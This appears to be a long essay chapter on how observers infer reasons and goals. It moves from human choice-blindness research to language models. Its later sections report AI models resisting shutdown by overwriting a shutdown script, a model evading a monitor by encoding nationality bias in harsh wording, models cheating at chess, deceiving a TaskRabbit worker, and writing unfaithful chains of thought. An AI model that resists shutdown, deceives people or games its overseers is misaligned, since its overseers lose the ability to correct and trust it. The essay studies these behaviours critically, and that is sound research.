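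The experiment shows that an observer can't tell a true explanation from a false one by how fluent or confident it is. It doesn't show that we usually explain our real choices wrongly, because the participants were explaining something they hadn't done. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues offered the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought no research programme was then pursuing.

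Neuroscientists had already seen such invented reasons in patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. From a set of other pictures, he then chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had not received the picture of the snow, so he explained the shovel by the claw. Few people have had this operation, and an ordinary person seldom has so little information about why they did something.

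### Noticing the switch and saying nothing

Other researchers have repeated the choice-blindness result, but detection rates vary widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computer-based study in Singapore, found that people noticed 16.9 per cent of switched faces at the time. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched samples of jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people noticed 40.5 per cent of the ratings that researchers had altered.

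Some people who don't mention a switch may still have noticed it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents mentioned about 10 per cent of the switches at the time but more than half when questioned afterwards. However, Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were simply afraid to speak up.

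Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. They objected to 56 per cent of the switches. When later asked to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet, they identified 83 per cent of those they had let pass. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted having made up reasons for them. People's pupils also widened at the switched pictures, whether or not they objected.

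The second experiment used faces, like the original, and the results were much less clear. People later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they hadn't commented on. If the same was true in 2005, when 87 per cent of the switches drew no comment at the time, about 60 per cent of all switches would still have gone unnoticed. This estimate is rough, because people forget unfamiliar faces quickly and may have noticed a switch they couldn't later identify. Wider pupils aren't conclusive either, because they could reflect surprise that the person wasn't aware of. Grassi and colleagues have shown that many seemingly blind people are just being polite or cooperative, but probably not that all of them are.

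Someone who knowingly invents a reason is not mistaken about herself, so the sincere-sounding answers in these experiments are weaker evidence of self-ignorance than they first appeared. But they are no more useful to an observer, who records a reason she never had whether she invented it knowingly or believed it.

### Whether a hidden cause defeats a stated reason

The people choosing stockings may also not have had a fair chance to answer correctly. The interviewer had asked for the best pair, which implied that one was better. A woman who replied that the pairs were all the same and she had taken the last one would have been refusing the task. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they were bad at predicting which situations those would be.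 They discovered the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with scent.

Even if everyone answered honestly, they may have described how they decided rather than what caused their decision. Suppose a woman feels the pairs from left to right, finds the last one softest and chooses it for that reason. "It felt softest" is then a true account of how she decided, even though the pair felt softest because of its position and she has no way of knowing that. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. People might be able to introspect the process without knowing its causes.

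But perhaps she took the last pair out of habit and thought of softness only when the interviewer asked. In that case softness played no part in her choice. The stockings experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities. The researchers could have asked some people to rate each pair for softness before anyone mentioned choosing. If the last pair got the highest ratings, softness would be a more plausible reason for choosing it.

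This defence works less well when people make a claim about the cause itself. In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold and rigid. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group's dislike of the teacher had evidently affected how his accent sounded to them, but they denied this and mostly said the accent had made them like him less. Their explanation may have been partly right, since the irritation could then have added to their dislike.

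People can be wrong about their reasons even when the choice is less trivial than picking stockings, such as whether to help a stranger who may be dying. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who overhear what sounds like a seizure in the next room are less likely to help when more others overhear it too. The researchers asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and participants kept saying that the presence of others had made no difference. However, people have to make this choice quickly and may be ashamed of their reasons.

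A decision that someone has weighed for weeks is different because the reasons existed before anyone asked for them. If a woman lists the advantages of two jobs, discusses them with her husband and takes the one nearer her mother, he could confirm that she talked about her mother. She may still have been swayed by an interviewer's charm, but that would be one influence among several.

### When people do know how they chose

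In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people can describe some of their choices very well. Participants made a hundred choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table of nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers used the choices to work out how much each feature had actually mattered. For example, if someone kept taking the larger home even when its kitchen was worse, size must have mattered more than the kitchen.

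The average correlation between what participants reported and what their choices revealed was .80 in one study of homes and .86 in another. When participants chose between films, it was .57. Decision scientists, 147 in all, had predicted an average correlation of only .44 for the features of homes. Some of the participants' accuracy was easy to achieve, because many had used only one feature and just had to name it. With those people excluded, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. Participants were worse at describing the method they had used to combine the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing.

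Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Morris and colleagues therefore showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing accurately how the participant had made them. These outsiders were less accurate than the participants, by an average of .17 for homes and .25 for films. Participants may have relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home, rather than on any memory of deciding. This hardly matters to an observer trying to understand them, because in both cases they know something the observer doesn't.

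This is consistent with the stockings result. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, showed them the nine features, and asked about those features. They didn't ask whether it mattered which home was on the left. People may know quite accurately how they weighed the things they considered without knowing that something they never considered also affected their choice.

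People also seem more likely to notice a switch when the choice is familiar or important to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands caught about 85 per cent of the switches, and another in which adults noticed nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

### What other people see better

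In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire asked which of people's traits others judge better than they do themselves. She compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by their friends and by strangers, and checked them all against tests and behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, while friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well.

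Vazire's explanation is that people easily feel their own anxiety, but others have trouble seeing it. Intelligence shows in what a person says and does, but people care so much about being clever that they judge their own intelligence badly. The same may apply to reasons. When a man turns down an invitation, he may know better than anyone that he was nervous, while his friends know better that he turns down every invitation from people richer than he is. But Vazire studied lasting traits, not reasons for particular actions, and someone who judges a friend's intelligence well may still be wrong about why she left early one night.

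Her finding helps us assess an old claim about interpretation. The German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834) held that an interpreter should try to understand an author first as well as the author did, and then better. Kant had already said that we sometimes understand Plato better than he understood himself, and Dilthey made this the final goal of interpretation. They thought that writers do a great deal without noticing, and that a careful reader has to notice it. A novelist can follow the rules of her language without being able to state them. She may also give every villain her father's habit of jingling his keys and not realize it until a critic points it out.

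The claim is convincing for patterns like this, because the critic can look at all the novels together, while she was writing them one at a time. He could test it by predicting what her unpublished drafts contain. The claim is much less convincing for her aim in a particular scene. If she says that she needed the keys so that the heroine could hear the villain coming, the critic has no better source. Even if the habit came from her father, the critic may be wrong to say that the scene is about her father.

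An interpreter doesn't understand an agent better merely by being someone else. The observers who guessed how facts about the job applicant would influence them made the same mistakes as the readers, because both relied on the same common sense. Nisbett and Wilson knew something that the people choosing stockings didn't, but only because they had counted 52 choices. An interpreter who claims to know better needs evidence of that kind, such as facts that the agent has forgotten or a comparison of cases. Without such evidence, both are guessing, and the agent has the advantage of having been there.

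### Why Helen refused a promotion

An observer could check his interpretation of an action against the agent's sincere report, the explanation that best fits her behaviour, or the explanation she would accept after reflecting on the evidence. These three criteria often support the same interpretation, but they can support different ones.

Suppose Helen runs a small firm and refuses to promote Martin. She says that his sales figures are weak, and she means it. But she has promoted several people with worse figures. Her deputy reviews thirty of her promotion decisions and finds that she nearly always refuses people who have contradicted her in meetings, as Martin has. She is surprised when he shows her the list. She agrees that the figures can't have been the reason, but she doesn't accept that she punishes people for disagreeing with her. After a few days' thought, she says that these people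 argued with her in front of customers, and that she doesn't trust them to be discreet.

She sincerely says that she refused Martin because of his figures. The best explanation of her behaviour is that she refused him because he had contradicted her. On reflection, she accepts the explanation that she thought him indiscreet.

Her sincere report is the best evidence of the refusal's subjective meaning, in Weber's sense. An observer who ignores the figures won't understand why she felt she was being fair. But if Martin wants to know what to do differently next year, he should pay more attention to the thirty decisions. Even these show only what usually moves her, and she may have refused him because of his figures this time. To check, the deputy could look for candidates who resemble Martin except that they hadn't contradicted her.

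The answer she gives on reflection is the hardest to judge. She may have recognised a concern she had all along but never put into words. Or she may have found a more respectable reason after the fact, as people do when they explain why they chose photographs they didn't choose. Her deputy can check whether she has also refused people who contradicted her, but never in front of customers. If she has, discretion doesn't explain those refusals, even if she now sincerely believes it does.

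## Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour

When Helen's deputy tried to work out why she had refused to promote Martin, he could assume that she wanted her firm to do well, that she disliked being embarrassed, and that she had made the decision. An observer cannot assume most of this about a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and then adjust them until they behave like helpful assistants. Many now also work as agents, which means that they write and run code, search the web or send messages on their own to complete a task. People who depend on these models would like to know what they are trying to achieve, but researchers disagree about whether they are trying to achieve anything.

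### What a model could mean by what it does

Weber counted behaviour as action only if the agent attaches a subjective meaning to it, so we can reasonably ask whether a language model acts at all. This is a different question from whether the model is conscious. Nagel thought we could ascribe beliefs and desires even to a robot that felt nothing.

One approach is Dennett's intentional stance, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) applies to language models. A programmer may explain Gemini's mistakes by saying that the model thinks she is using one tool when she is using another. If the mistakes stop once she tells it which tool she uses, the explanation was a good one. Smith and colleagues accept that this leaves the details of a belief open. For example, a man who says he left his keycard at home may have no exact belief about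 whether it is on the bed or in his coat.

Other philosophers think a system has beliefs or goals only if something inside it represents them, as Fodor argued about people. The two views conflict over an imaginary program that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. With a good enough table, we could predict the program's replies by treating it as a person with opinions, but nothing inside it would represent those opinions. Real language models don't work like this, so researchers can look inside them for representations of a goal.

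The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that language models play roles. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to an accomplished actor. If the actor plays a gangster who kneecaps his rivals, we learn nothing about what the actor wants or how he will behave after the play.

An observer must decide whether he is looking for the goals of the model, a character or a single run. The trained model is a very large set of numbers that can produce many characters, including the helpful assistant most users meet, which can itself play other parts on request. Each run has its own instructions and may have no information about the thousands of others going on at the same time. An observer needs to know the character's goals to predict the next line of a scene, but to predict what the model will do in a different scene, he needs to know what,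 if anything, stays the same between characters.

Smith and colleagues found that it can be hard to tell whether a model is playing a part. In one honesty test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote that it snapped to attention with its "posture ramrod straight", as if it were writing a novel. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write such instructions, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini.

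But when they simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different language model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to say anything else. They think Gemini may have come to believe it. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, though an observer who knew only that the statement was false might have called it a lie.

### Animals have known drives

When a dog stares at an unattended sandwich and then looks round for its owner, most people can guess what it is thinking, because they know it wants the sandwich. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two often lets us infer the third. With animals, we usually know the desire already. Biologists joke about the "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), and one of these is a reasonable guess in most situations. An observer can therefore infer what the animal believes from what it does.

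Nobody has a similar list for language models. Smith and colleagues think that saying a model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that its developers used to adjust it, is like saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution favoured animals that left more descendants, but a hungry dog isn't thinking about descendants. The observer is uncertain about both the model's beliefs and its desires, and has only its behaviour as evidence.

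In a conversation, an observer can learn less from a chatbot's behaviour than from an animal's or a person's. We catch liars by comparing what they say with what they do. If a man says the ice is safe but walks round the pond, his route shows what he believes. If a chatbot that only writes text contradicts itself, the observer has two statements and no action to show which one it believes. The observer can learn more from agents that run code or spend money, because he can compare those actions with what they say.

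The observer also has to decide whether the behaviour involves any plan at all. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct. A harder case is a dog that whines at the door as though it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably isn't thinking about what its owner believes.

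Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide the real reason for its judgements, or training might have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, without any grasp of what the habit achieved. They think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow, but say it would take further investigation to find out.

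### Working backwards to a reward function

Computer scientists have turned the inference from behaviour to goals into a mathematical problem. When they build an artificial agent, they often write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and train the agent to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, they work backwards from the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation, to a reward function that would make this behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early methods for this in 2000. The aim has mostly been to let machines learn what people want, but the same mathematics applies when the observed agent is a machine.

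Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions can fit one policy. Suppose a warehouse robot always takes its parcels to bay A and never to bay B. Its reward function might give 1 point for A and 0 for B, or 10 for A and 5 for B. This ambiguity is harmless, because the robot prefers A either way. But the robot might instead have no preference between the bays and go to A because it is nearer. The observer can test this by moving the bays. If the robot always chooses the best action according to its reward function, an observer can in principle discover its preferences by watching it in enough different warehouses.

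Real agents make mistakes, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this makes the problem much worse. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the agent's wishes into actions, including all its biases and blunders. The observer sees only the actions that result. At least three combinations fit anything he sees:

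| What the robot wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To use bay A (A scores 1, B scores 0) | It takes the option with the highest score | Goes to bay A |
| To avoid bay A (A scores −1, B scores 0) | It takes the option with the lowest score | Goes to bay A |
| Nothing (both score 0) | It goes to bay A whatever the scores are | Goes to bay A |

Watching the agent for longer doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and all three still fit.

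Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the explanation that a robot wants one thing and unfailingly does the opposite, though most people would dismiss it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Adding two minus signs, one to the wishes and one to the planner, turns a sensible explanation into its perverse opposite. An explanation without any goal is shorter still, because it just lists what the agent does.

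A realistic account of a person's wishes and mistakes, however, is long, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a rule that favours the shortest explanation will tend to reject the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account was short.

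The three explanations predict the same behaviour, but it matters which is true once somebody acts on one of them. If engineers give the robot a better planner, it will carry on as before if its goal was to use bay A, but it will send every parcel to bay B if its goal was to avoid A.

People often interpret each other successfully, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. It is unclear how many of these assumptions an observer can justifiably apply to a language model. The observer can probably rule out the perverse explanation, that the model reliably acts against its own goals, because developers select models that succeed at tasks and are unlikely to end up with one like that. It is much harder to rule out the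 explanation that the model has no goal, which could well be true of the model that summarised loan applications.

### If the observer knows the goal

An observer who knows what an agent wants can learn a lot about what it believes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can follow many different instructions. Their method resembles Ramsey's bets about rain. They give the agent a choice between two goals, and achieving either counts as success. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows which outcome it treats as more probable.

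An observer who sees enough of these choices can reconstruct how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The estimate is more accurate when the agent is more reliable and can handle longer sequences of steps. Suppose a door opens on half of all attempts, and the agent does as well as possible at tasks of up to 51 steps. The theorem guarantees that the observer's estimate of how often the door opens will be within 10 percentage points of the truth, or within 5 if the tasks can be up to 201 steps. The proof requires that the surroundings don't change over time and that the agent can see them completely and get from any state to any other.

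An agent can be right about everything it has met so far and still surprise an observer who knows exactly what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants to help as many patients as it can. Patients fall into five equally common types. Nobody can tell the types apart, but they differ in blood pressure and in which treatment works. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure.

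The observer doesn't know how the AI thinks the second drug will change the effects of the treatments. The table compares two models of the disease that the AI might have learned. Each cell gives the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Results without the drug | Results with the drug, first model | Results with the drug, second model |
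|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | Poor | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | Poor | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | Good | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | Poor | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Share helped | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observations. They differ only over patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. An AI with the first model expects treatment 1 to help 80 per cent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 to help 20 per cent, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with the second model expects treatment 0 to help 80 per cent and treatment 1 to help 40 per cent, so it chooses treatment 0. The observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose until somebody gives it a patient who takes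 the drug.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision when the best result the AI could expect from it falls short of the worst it could expect from the alternative. In the example, 40 per cent of patients already have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these and treatment 0 for half of them, and the drug won't change that. The results for the other 60 per cent are unknown. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps none of them and treatment 0 helps them all, so treatment 1 works for 40 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. In the best case, treatment 1 works for 100 per cent and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Since either treatment could do better, the observer can't rule out either.

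Now suppose that 80 per cent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and that the treatments worked for them in the same proportions. In the worst case, treatment 1 would then help 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 only 60 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. Behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new situation resembles those the agent has often met. It also helps to have seen the agent in several different environments. But if the observer and the AI know only that something about the patients will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long he has watched.

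The theorem assumes that the AI is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it, that it chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that the observer can see the results the AI cares about. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can relax each assumption, but his predictions become less certain. For example, the AI may be pursuing its own idea of health, which usually but not always agrees with the hospital's test. If the observer has no idea how closely the two agree, he can't predict anything about the AI's choice for patients on the drug.

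This last assumption is the hardest to defend for language models, because what they care about is what is in dispute. The theorem also limits only what an observer can learn by watching, so a hospital could test the AI on a few simulated patients who take the second drug and see what it prescribes. This is a sensible precaution, but an AI that recognises a simulation may behave differently in one.

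### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models resisted being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the experiments, which Schlatter and colleagues ran. A model answered a series of questions, using a command to call up each one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further questions. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the questions were maths problems, and models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when explicitly told not to.

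A model that does this may be aiming to go on existing, or only to finish the maths. Or it may have conflicting instructions, to answer the questions and to let itself be shut down, and be uncertain which takes priority.

Summerfield and colleagues think that many such experiments show no more than the last of these. They give the example of a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other. They argue that a model that sometimes finishes its task and sometimes shuts down is doing the same thing, and that this sounds frightening only because of the story around it.

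Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and changed them to test this. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had previously resisted shutdown, that it must allow the shutdown even if this left its tasks unfinished. The model then stopped resisting.

Palisade's own results with a firmer instruction were less uniform. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that when the user told models to comply with shutdown requests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 avoided shutdown in 0 and 2 per cent of runs respectively, while xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 72 per cent. According to the paper, most of the results for twelve of the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

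For GPT-5 and o3, then, a conflict between instructions probably explains most of the behaviour. They may still have preferred to carry on, just as an employee who goes home when her manager tells her to may have wanted to stay. But if they did, the preference was weak enough for one sentence to override it.

Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour much less well. The model may have been trying to finish the problems or to avoid being shut down, or it may just have been bad at following instructions that interrupt a task. Following the dessert comparison, researchers could test this by giving it an equally firm instruction to stop for some harmless reason, such as letting another program use the computer for a minute. If it ignored that too, its behaviour would have little to do with shutdown. They could also try to shut it down after the last problem, when it had nothing left to finish. If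 it still resisted, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as an attempt to finish the problems or a failure to follow instructions that interrupt a task.

### The chimpanzee who signed "water bird"

Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of people who tried to teach apes language. They define scheming as an AI's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner brought up a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this for a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately.

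The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast for ape sign language and had his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Unlike the other researchers, he recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted what happened in them. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest sentence was sixteen signs asking for an orange, in no particular order. He had apparently learned that if he kept signing, he would eventually get the orange.

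Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. They say that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often use no control condition, don't specify in advance what would count as scheming, and describe the results in words like "pretending". In one of the most famous anecdotes, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and told him that it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In another study, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, because these might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they may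 just be bad moves.

These criticisms are mostly fair, and the critics say they make them because they take the danger seriously. Their advice to prefer simple explanations is less helpful than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns a technical kind of simplicity, but ordinary simplicity has a similar problem. Once somebody has given a model instructions, "it was following instructions" and "it wanted to win" are both simple explanations of almost anything it does. Terrace discredited the ape research by finding that the trainers' prompts came before Nim's signs, not by preferring the duller explanation.

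The comparison with an actor is also limited. An actor knows when the play is over, but a model that treats its instructions as a script may treat real instructions the same way. If the model has access to a company's email, a threat it sends in character will still reach the recipient.

### Goals that researchers planted themselves

Researchers can check an interpretation of a person's actions against her own report, but with a language model they can set the right answer in advance, by training the model to have a particular goal and asking other people to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this with a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score such models during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and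 its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only talk to the model, as a customer would.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result fits the theorems, since the team that failed was the one that could observe only behaviour. The training data may also have made the task unrealistically easy, because a planted goal leaves traces there that one that arose by accident might not.

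Researchers may be wrong about what a model believes even when they have tried to plant the belief themselves. Smith and colleagues had hoped that planted beliefs would solve the problem of not knowing what a model really thinks, but they changed their minds. One way to plant a belief is to write many documents about an imaginary world in which it is true, and train the model on them. Smith and colleagues cite research by Slocum and others, which found that this works only sometimes and is less likely to work when the belief is implausible. To find out whether it has worked, researchers have to question the model and watch what it does, just as they would with an unaltered model.

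Confirming that a model has learned a planted belief is harder if researchers also train the model to hide it, because they can't check by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect other behaviour, so that researchers can look for those effects instead. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to believe that the user was of a particular gender and not to say so, and the belief still influenced the models' answers.

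### Looking for a map inside the model

A model that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish the two by studying both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through square grids with walls to a square that the instructions named as the goal. The researchers therefore knew the intended goal and could calculate the best move at every point.

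The model mostly behaved as though it were trying to reach the goal in each grid. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might have concluded that its goal was to collect keys.

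Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented its position and surroundings by training a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal numbers. The probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid, with about 70 per cent of the squares right. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but was vague about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of its surroundings rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

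That is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the wrong moves would also fit a map taken from a different game. The model has only four possible moves, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so a wrong move will quite often be right on some other map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed map did, though this may be because the probe had to choose one square each for the model and the goal when the model's representation of their positions was imprecise.

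The researchers also tested whether changing the map would change the model's moves, as it should if the model used the map to choose them. They replaced some of the numbers inside the model with numbers from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. When they did this at one layer, in the places where the probe had found the map, the moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the numbers in every layer at once, and then only at the description of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. The probe may have found a by-product of the model's reasoning that has no effect on its moves.

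## Whether an artificial agent's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model, unlike a warehouse robot, can explain its actions in writing. An observer who wonders why a model picked up a useless key can read the reasoning it wrote beforehand or ask it afterwards. These explanations may be unreliable, because language models learned to explain themselves from text that people wrote, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people explaining their own choices often give whatever reason would seem plausible to anyone. If the explanations were reliable, the observer would hardly need to infer the model's goals from its behaviour.

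### Before the act and after it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Suppose a company's model must choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch. It writes that Alder is cheaper, that Birch delivers faster and that the order is urgent, and then it chooses Birch. Its chain of thought is faithful to the degree that these considerations led to the choice. If it would have chosen Birch anyway because Birch was listed first, the chain of thought is unfaithful even if every statement in it is true. A faithful chain of thought can also contain mistakes. If Birch is in fact the slower supplier, the statement that it delivers faster is false, but it is still the model's real reason if it led to the choice.

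The manager may also ask the model afterwards why it chose Birch. Its answer is faithful to the degree that it identifies what produced the choice. The model writes this answer by processing the whole conversation again, with her question at the end, and may give an explanation that anyone could have made up from the same text. In a long task, the model may not have all of that text, because the software around it regularly replaces older parts of the record with a summary.

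As Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, there is no specific reason why a chain of thought must reflect the process that produced the answer. A model learns from its training text which kinds of reasons usually accompany which kinds of choices. Developers then reward it for answers that are correct or that people like. The model is rewarded for a correct answer whether or not its written reasoning led to it. Rewarding explanations that people like favours those that sound sensible, since raters can't see what happened inside the model. Penalising a model for stating bad reasons can make its explanations even less accurate. The model that summarised loan applications learned to stop mentioning nationality but still treated some nationalities less favourably.

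### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of faithfulness in 2023. Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question without and then with a cue that points to a particular answer. In one version, the cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. If the model answers C without the cue and A with it, the cue probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

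In 2025 Anthropic gave this test to models that write long chains of thought. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These figures are the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model mentioned the hint, adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

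Later results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed, so a user who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. These two percentages come from a keyword search, which can find a mention of the hint but can't show whether the model relied on it.

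Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model performs a vast number of small calculations in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. Many of the chains of thought that the hint test counts as unfaithful pass other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation for their answers.

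The objection is good if the model worked through the question and the hint only settled a close decision, but it is less convincing if the hint alone determined the answer. A manager who hires his nephew may truthfully say that the young man is punctual, cheap and available on Monday. This account omits the main reason the nephew got the job, which is that they are related.

### Reasoning that has to go on the page

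In these tests the model doesn't need its written reasoning, because it can read the hint and pick the option. But a model can perform only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next word. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, just as most people need paper to multiply 4,817 by 9,263. Changing a digit in their working would change the answer, so the working is part of how they reach it. Similarly, a model could hardly plan a long and complicated attack without writing some of the plan where a reader could find it.

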